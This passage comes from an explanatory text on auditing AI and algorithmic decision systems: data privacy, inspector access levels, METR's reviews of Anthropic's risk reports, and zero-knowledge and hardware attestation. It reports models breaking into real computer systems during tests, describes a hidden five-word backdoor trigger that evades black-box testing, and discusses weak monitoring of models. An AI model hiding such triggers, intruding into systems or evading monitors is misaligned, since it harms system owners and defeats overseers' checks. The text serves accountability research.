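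Hall and colleagues note that the software industry similarly warned for decades that openness would hurt innovation, and that growing transparency does not seem to have seriously harmed the industry. That is encouraging, but software companies could usually publish a design without publishing their customers' data, and the two are harder to separate in a trained model.

### Other people's records

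Personal data are a separate reason to withhold training records. A company can waive its own trade secrets but not a claimant's privacy. The privacy risk also lasts longer. A training method may be worthless to rivals in three years, but a record of someone's illness or debts can still harm them decades later.

Removing names is often not enough. Suppose the invented benefits office publishes its 10,000 files with only each claimant's date of birth, sex and outcome. If the claimants are between 20 and 75, there are about 55 × 365 × 2 = 40,150 combinations of birth date and sex. If the claimants were spread evenly over these, about 78 percent would have a combination that no other claimant shares. A neighbour who knows that someone claims benefits, and knows their birthday and age, could look up whether the office had investigated them.

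Hall and colleagues describe how researchers identified people in supposedly anonymous data from Netflix and AOL, and how Latanya Sweeney did the same with American medical data using date of birth, sex and postcode. Nobody could withdraw the data once they were public.

Most disclosures don't raise this problem. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* finds that the vast majority of the information people want about large models includes no personal data, although a company's internal training data might. An office can publish the number of files, the label, the period and the share of each group without releasing the files. It should combine very small groups, because an entry like "one claimant from Iceland, investigated" identifies the person even without a name.

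Trained models can leak records too. Some attacks reveal whether a particular person was in the training data, and others reconstruct part of a record. Oksuz and colleagues found that explanations can help with both kinds of attack, and that a letter explaining one person's score can reveal private details about that person if someone else obtains it. The risk depends on the model. Cnaf's table of weights summarises 12,000 files in a few dozen numbers and probably reveals very little about any one household, but a large language model can repeat whole passages from its training data.

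CK needed a list of other people's scores, which might have shown whether the firm had applied the same rule to everyone, but those people had not agreed to let her see their credit ratings. The judges gave the same answer as for trade secrets. The firm must show the list to the authority or court, which decides how much of it, if any, she may see.

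## Disclosure to selected inspectors, and proof without publication

The main attraction of restricted access is that an inspector can check details on behalf of people who aren't allowed to see them. CK had no right to look through other people's credit ratings, but an authority or a court could do it for her. An inspector who learns a tax authority's threshold isn't filing a false claim that could be adjusted to avoid it, and one who learns a company's training recipe can sign a contract not to use it. But the public has to rely on an inspector it usually didn't choose, who may not be free to report everything.

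### Who chooses the inspector

| Inspector | Who chooses | What the inspector may see | What the inspector may publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | The state | Whatever the law lets it demand | Decisions, without confidential details |
| Court | The court, which may appoint an expert | The material in dispute in one case | A judgment, sometimes with a closed part |
| Vetted researcher | The researcher applies and a national authority approves | Platform data needed for one project | Results, without personal data or trade secrets |
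| Contracted evaluator | The company under inspection | Whatever the company agrees to show | Whatever the agreement allows |

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) gives both regulators and vetted researchers access to data. Its strictest duties fall on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. *Unpacking the EU's Digital Services Act Delegated Regulation on Data Access* (van de Kerkhof, 2025) explains that Article 40(1) lets authorities request data from these companies. Authorities can also make them explain how they designed and tested their algorithms, and can fine a company that refuses. But a regulator may use such powers badly, as New York's department did when it overlooked most of the potential violations in employers' bias audits.

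A court has similar powers but uses them only when somebody sues, and only for that case. The public may learn who won but not why, as happened when the tribunal in Elsbury's case put its detailed reasons in a confidential annex.

Researchers' access to platform data used to depend on voluntary cooperation on mutually beneficial terms, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells. Since 29 October 2025, qualified researchers have been able to request unpublished data, including data on how recommendation algorithms work, according to Agence Europe's *DSA* (2025). They must belong to independent scientific institutions and have no commercial ties, according to *The European Commission has adopted a delegated act on access to data* (2025) by the Polish regulator UKE. They must also commit to publishing their results free of charge. A platform can object that access would expose trade secrets or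 weaken its security, but it must propose an alternative.

A researcher could try this route to get the ranking weights that X left out of its January 2026 release. The request would have to concern "systemic risks", such as disinformation. *Verified Researchers and Data Access*, from the Croatian regulator HAKOM, says that access is limited to what the research needs. The route doesn't cover benefits offices, banks or employers.

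### Why asking a system questions is not enough

An inspector's report is worth little if the inspector saw too little. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguish several levels of access:

| Access | What the auditor gets | What it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Answers to the auditor's own questions | Standard tests and attacks written by hand |
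| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as the probability of each token | Attacks that use this information to find weak points |
| White-box | The parameters, the model's internal activity and permission to train it further | Much faster searches for failures, and for abilities that ordinary questions don't bring out |
| Outside-the-box | Code, training data, deployment details, internal test results | Tracing a fault to its cause and choosing better tests |

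Their main argument against relying on black-box access is that a model has too many possible inputs to test. Suppose somebody has trained a model to misbehave whenever it reads one specific five-word sequence. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words there are 10²⁰ such sequences, so an auditor who tries a million at random has a 1 in 100 trillion chance of finding the right one.

Black-box access also prevents auditors from studying the parts of a system separately. If a chatbot refuses a dangerous request, the auditor can't tell whether the model refused or a filter blocked its answer. The difference matters if someone might steal the model or switch off the filter. A developer who knows the test questions can also correct the answers to those questions without fixing the underlying fault.

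Outside-the-box access is often easier to provide than the parameters and can be more useful. An auditor of the American health score, for example, needed to know that it was trained to predict cost.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* puts more emphasis on the strengths of black-box tests, which work on any kind of model, reveal little to a potential thief, and measure how the system actually behaves. It treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit and leaves open when auditors need more, which is compatible with Casper and colleagues' position. Both positions conflict with that of companies that want auditors to have only black-box access. Casper and colleagues cite Google, which told the EU in 2021 that there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than reading its source code.

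When Casper and colleagues wrote, the known outside audits of private leading models had used black-box access plus limited documents such as model cards. Some auditors now get much more. In September 2026 METR (2026), a non-profit in Berkeley that tests advanced models, reported on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1. METR had ten business days of access to the model, including its visible reasoning. Anthropic also shared scores on 212 benchmarks, answered a questionnaire and let METR interview a member of staff. Most of what is new is outside-the-box access, and much of it is the company's own results.

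Companies can give auditors white-box access without handing over a copy of the model. Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors run any analysis they like on the company's computers, or work in a secure room, with contracts to back this up. Amsterdam had used a simpler version when it ran the journalists' tests itself. Casper and colleagues also want auditors to state what access they had, since finding no problem is much weaker evidence after a week of asking the model questions than after a month with its parameters.

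### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argued that catastrophic harm from misalignment was unlikely. Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Anthropic removed some passages before publishing the report, but let METR read the internal version.

METR published the result, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), on 20 October. The reviewers relied solely on the internal report and called their work relatively lightweight. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

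The internal version contained examples that the public one did not, and these led the reviewers to conclude that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The public report has a detailed appendix on how Anthropic monitors its own use of the models, including sections on tests of the monitoring and on its limitations. A careful outsider could have read all of it and still come away with too favourable a view of the monitoring.

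The public learned from the review that the missing examples mattered and in which direction, but not what they were or how much weaker the monitoring was, so nobody outside can judge whether the reviewers drew the right conclusion. Anthropic may have had a good reason to withhold the examples, since an account of what a monitor missed could help someone get past it. A company in this position could still publish a count, such as "the monitor missed 6 of 40 test cases", which would be much less useful to an attacker than the cases themselves.

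Anthropic also had the right to redact the review or veto its publication. Jurkovic and colleagues state that Anthropic redacted nothing and that they changed some wording and a point of methodology, but none of their conclusions. That is reassuring about this review, but under terms like these, readers can't know whether a company has vetoed a different one, because it would not have been published.

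METR got better terms for its next review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November. Anthropic shared extensive internal data as well as the private report. Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose any redactions and whether any findings depended significantly on the redacted information.

This review dealt with how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares Anthropic's public and private answers. Anthropic said publicly that AI made the research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Its central estimate in the private report was just under 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but also found it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated from the private figures that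 one indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

Anthropic's public sentence was accurate, since 1.97 is less than 2, but a reader could just as easily have taken it to mean 1.3. METR agreed that catastrophic risk was low but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Brinsa's complaint that the public got a verdict without the evidence is largely true, but one number from a private document was enough to correct the impression that Anthropic's sentence left.

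### Capture, incomplete access and silence

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that each leading developer let outside evaluators such as METR work inside the company with access like an employee's, and compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place in banks. SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, answers the question in the title with a flat "No". The article makes several objections:

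- **Social ties.** METR itself says that some of its staff have strong ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them.
- **Size.** METR has about 35 employees, and Anthropic has thousands.
- **Money.** METR refuses cash from AI companies but accepts free use of their models, which is worth a lot. Some of its grant money also came through a programme financed by a funder whose main backers have invested in Anthropic.
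- **Authority.** Bank supervisors work for the government, but Anthropic can end METR's access whenever it likes.

METR's published work is the best reply to the charge of capture. In *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR wrote of an earlier Anthropic report, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." Anthropic invited METR back. So METR can criticise the company in public and keep its access, although none of the criticism so far seems to have stopped Anthropic from selling a product. The objection about authority is harder to answer. METR could hire more people and move offices, but only a law or a binding contract could stop a company from dismissing an evaluator it disliked. Regulators can be captured too, but the companies they inspect can't replace them.

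Access can also be incomplete. MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026) describes an outside investigation of an attack on Hugging Face in which about 700 AI agents took part. The investigators, from METR and another research group, reached major findings only after OpenAI supplied more complete data. A report based on the earlier data would have missed those findings but looked just as independent.

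This can happen even when a company isn't hiding anything. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had broken into real computer systems during tests. It had found them by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), that scan missed a set of relevant transcripts, which staff noticed in August while collecting material for an inspector, METR. The set contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. Because a company's own search can miss things, an inspector should ask for a list of everything the company holds and choose from that, instead of accepting a selection.

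The other common worry is that inspectors can't speak freely. METR addresses this by adding a short statement about redactions to its reports. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot assessment of four companies, states that, except where noted, no further redacted information was important to its conclusions. Readers then at least know when a conclusion rests on something they can't see.

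Cotra (2026), who worked on the Hugging Face investigation, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible, not just a judgment. Other scientists would still have to trust that the evaluators weren't lying, but not that they had interpreted the evidence well. Publishing the evidence would also make a lazy or overly friendly evaluator easier to spot. She accepts that trade secrets and lack of time limit what evaluators can publish, and says that her own team published its methods but not its prompts or code. However, the more of this evidence a company allows evaluators to publish, the less disclosure to selected inspectors differs from ordinary publication.

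### Committing to a secret model

An operator can also prove some things about a secret model without showing it to an inspector. The operator first publishes a *commitment*, a kind of digital fingerprint calculated from the model's parameters. Nobody can work out the parameters from the fingerprint, and the operator can't later find a different model that matches it.

With a small model, someone could guess the weights, calculate the fingerprint for each guess and see which one matches. The operator prevents this by mixing in a long random number.

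The second step is a *zero-knowledge proof*, which shows that the committed model produced a particular result and reveals nothing else about the model. The lender's score from the previous section can show the basic idea. The score was 20 + 4 × years − 15 × missed payments, and the lender wants to keep these three numbers secret. Let *G* and *H* be two public points on an elliptic curve. Anyone can add such points or multiply them by whole numbers, but nobody can feasibly work backwards from the result. The lender picks random numbers *a*, *b* and *c* and publishes three commitments:

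*C*₀ = 20*G* + *aH*

*C*₁ = 4*G* + *bH*

*C*₂ = −15*G* + *cH*

An applicant has been at her address for three years and has missed one payment. She combines the commitments using her own data:

*C*₀ + 3*C*₁ + *C*₂ = (20 + 12 − 15)*G* + (*a* + 3*b* + *c*)*H* = 17*G* + (*a* + 3*b* + *c*)*H*

The lender tells her that her score is 17 and gives her the sum *a* + 3*b* + *c* as one number. She calculates the right-hand side and sees that it matches. If the lender had scored her by a different rule and got 12, it could not have found a number that made the two sides match. She now knows that the lender used the committed weights, but not what they are.

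This does not stop applicants from pooling their scores to work out the weights. A more elaborate proof could also hide the score and show only that it was below the lender's limit.

A language model is much harder, because one answer takes billions of calculations. The proof has to be quicker to check than the calculations are to repeat, and random checks make this possible. Suppose a company claims to have multiplied two tables of 1,000 by 1,000 numbers. Repeating the work the ordinary way takes a billion multiplications. A checker can instead multiply both sides of the claim by the same random column of 1,000 numbers, which takes about three million multiplications, and a wrong answer will almost certainly produce a mismatch. In a zero-knowledge proof, the checker does something similar with committed numbers.

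The steps in a language model that aren't simple multiplications take the longest to prove. In *zkLLMPoT* (2026), a system for proving facts about training, 56 to 64 percent of the proving time went to a single operation called softmax, which turns scores into shares that add up to 1.

### What the proofs cost

Until recently, such proofs were too slow to use in a real service. *DiFR* (2025) cites an estimate for a model with 13 billion parameters. For an answer of 2,000 tokens, preparing the commitments would take about 23 days and proving the answer another 18.

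A year later, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presented FlashProve, a prototype built with researchers at EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare. The team tested it on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters but uses only about 17 billion of them for each token. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, gives the figures:

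| | FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|
| Committing to the model | About 39 minutes, once for roughly 16 million requests |
| Speed of proving, on one graphics processor | About 110 tokens per second |
| Size of a proof for 1,024 tokens | 18.78 MB |
| Time to check that proof | About 17 seconds |
| Computing cost compared with just answering | About 72 times as much, or 94 times at the heaviest load |

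At that speed, proving 1,024 tokens takes a little over nine seconds. Few companies would pay 72 times as much for every answer, but they only need to prove a sample. Suppose a service gives 100,000 answers a day and has to prove 100 that outsiders pick at random afterward. The proofs would add about 7 percent to its computing costs. If the service secretly used a cheaper model for 5 percent of its answers, it would have a 99.4 percent chance of failing to prove at least one of the 100. The statistical tests that compare a model's answers with a reference copy did not detect the same kind of substitution.

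Faster proofs exist, but they have drawbacks. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) compares its own method with an older zero-knowledge system, which needed 388 seconds to prove one run of a model with 7 billion parameters. The new method takes a few milliseconds. It is a spot check that opens only some paths through the network, and it sends the checker the actual weights along those paths. An operator who wants to keep all the weights secret can't use it in that form.

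Proofs about training are at an earlier stage. *zkLLMPoT* took from 15.7 seconds for a model with 125 million parameters to 130.6 seconds for one with 13 billion. Those times cover a single challenge of 512 tokens, while developers train large models on trillions of tokens.

### Attestation by secure hardware

Secure hardware offers a cheaper alternative, at the price of trusting the company that made the chip. Some processors can set aside a protected area whose contents even the computer's owner can't read. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), which applies the method to software that helps to assess grant applications, explains how a chip can vouch for what is running there:

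1. The operator loads a program into the protected area.
2. The processor calculates a fingerprint of the program and its settings.
3. The checker sends a random number.
4. The processor signs the fingerprint and the number together, with a key that the checker can trace back to the manufacturer.

The random number prevents the operator from reusing an old report. The checker then compares the fingerprint with that of a program somebody has already examined. The fingerprint covers only what was present at the start, so if the program loads a model afterwards, the program must check and report the model's fingerprint too.

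*Attestable Audits* (Beresford, 2025) proposes running whole audits this way. The developer loads the model, the auditor loads the test questions, and neither can see what the other loaded. The hardware runs the test and signs the result, which then goes into a public registry. Users can later check that the service they are using runs the tested model. This would let the invented benefits office prove its claim that "the model is the one that we tested", which is nearly impossible with a model card. But a flaw in the chip or a stolen key would let a dishonest operator sign anything.

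### What a proof leaves open

A proof is reliable only if the software that checks it works correctly. FlashProve includes a proof in Lean, a program for verifying mathematics, that its protocol has the claimed properties. However, Pogorelec notes that the system exists as a paper, a Lean protocol and running code, and that the team doesn't promise that all three match. The program that produces the proofs has not been formally verified in the same way. If the checking software is sound, a mistake in that program shouldn't make a false proof pass, but it could leak something about the model.

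The operator also chooses what to commit to, so it can commit to a badly biased model and then prove, correctly, that this model produced all its decisions. If the operator adds standing instructions, as xAI does for Grok, the proof has to cover those too. In a benefits office, the proof would show that the score came from the committed weights and the data on file, but not that the data were right or that an officer considered the score.

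A proof also doesn't show that the test was the right one. If an employer leaves rejected women out of the file it gives to the auditor, secure hardware can run the audit correctly and still sign an impact ratio that makes the employer look fairer than it is. Only someone with the full list of applicants would notice, and the employer would have to give them access to it.
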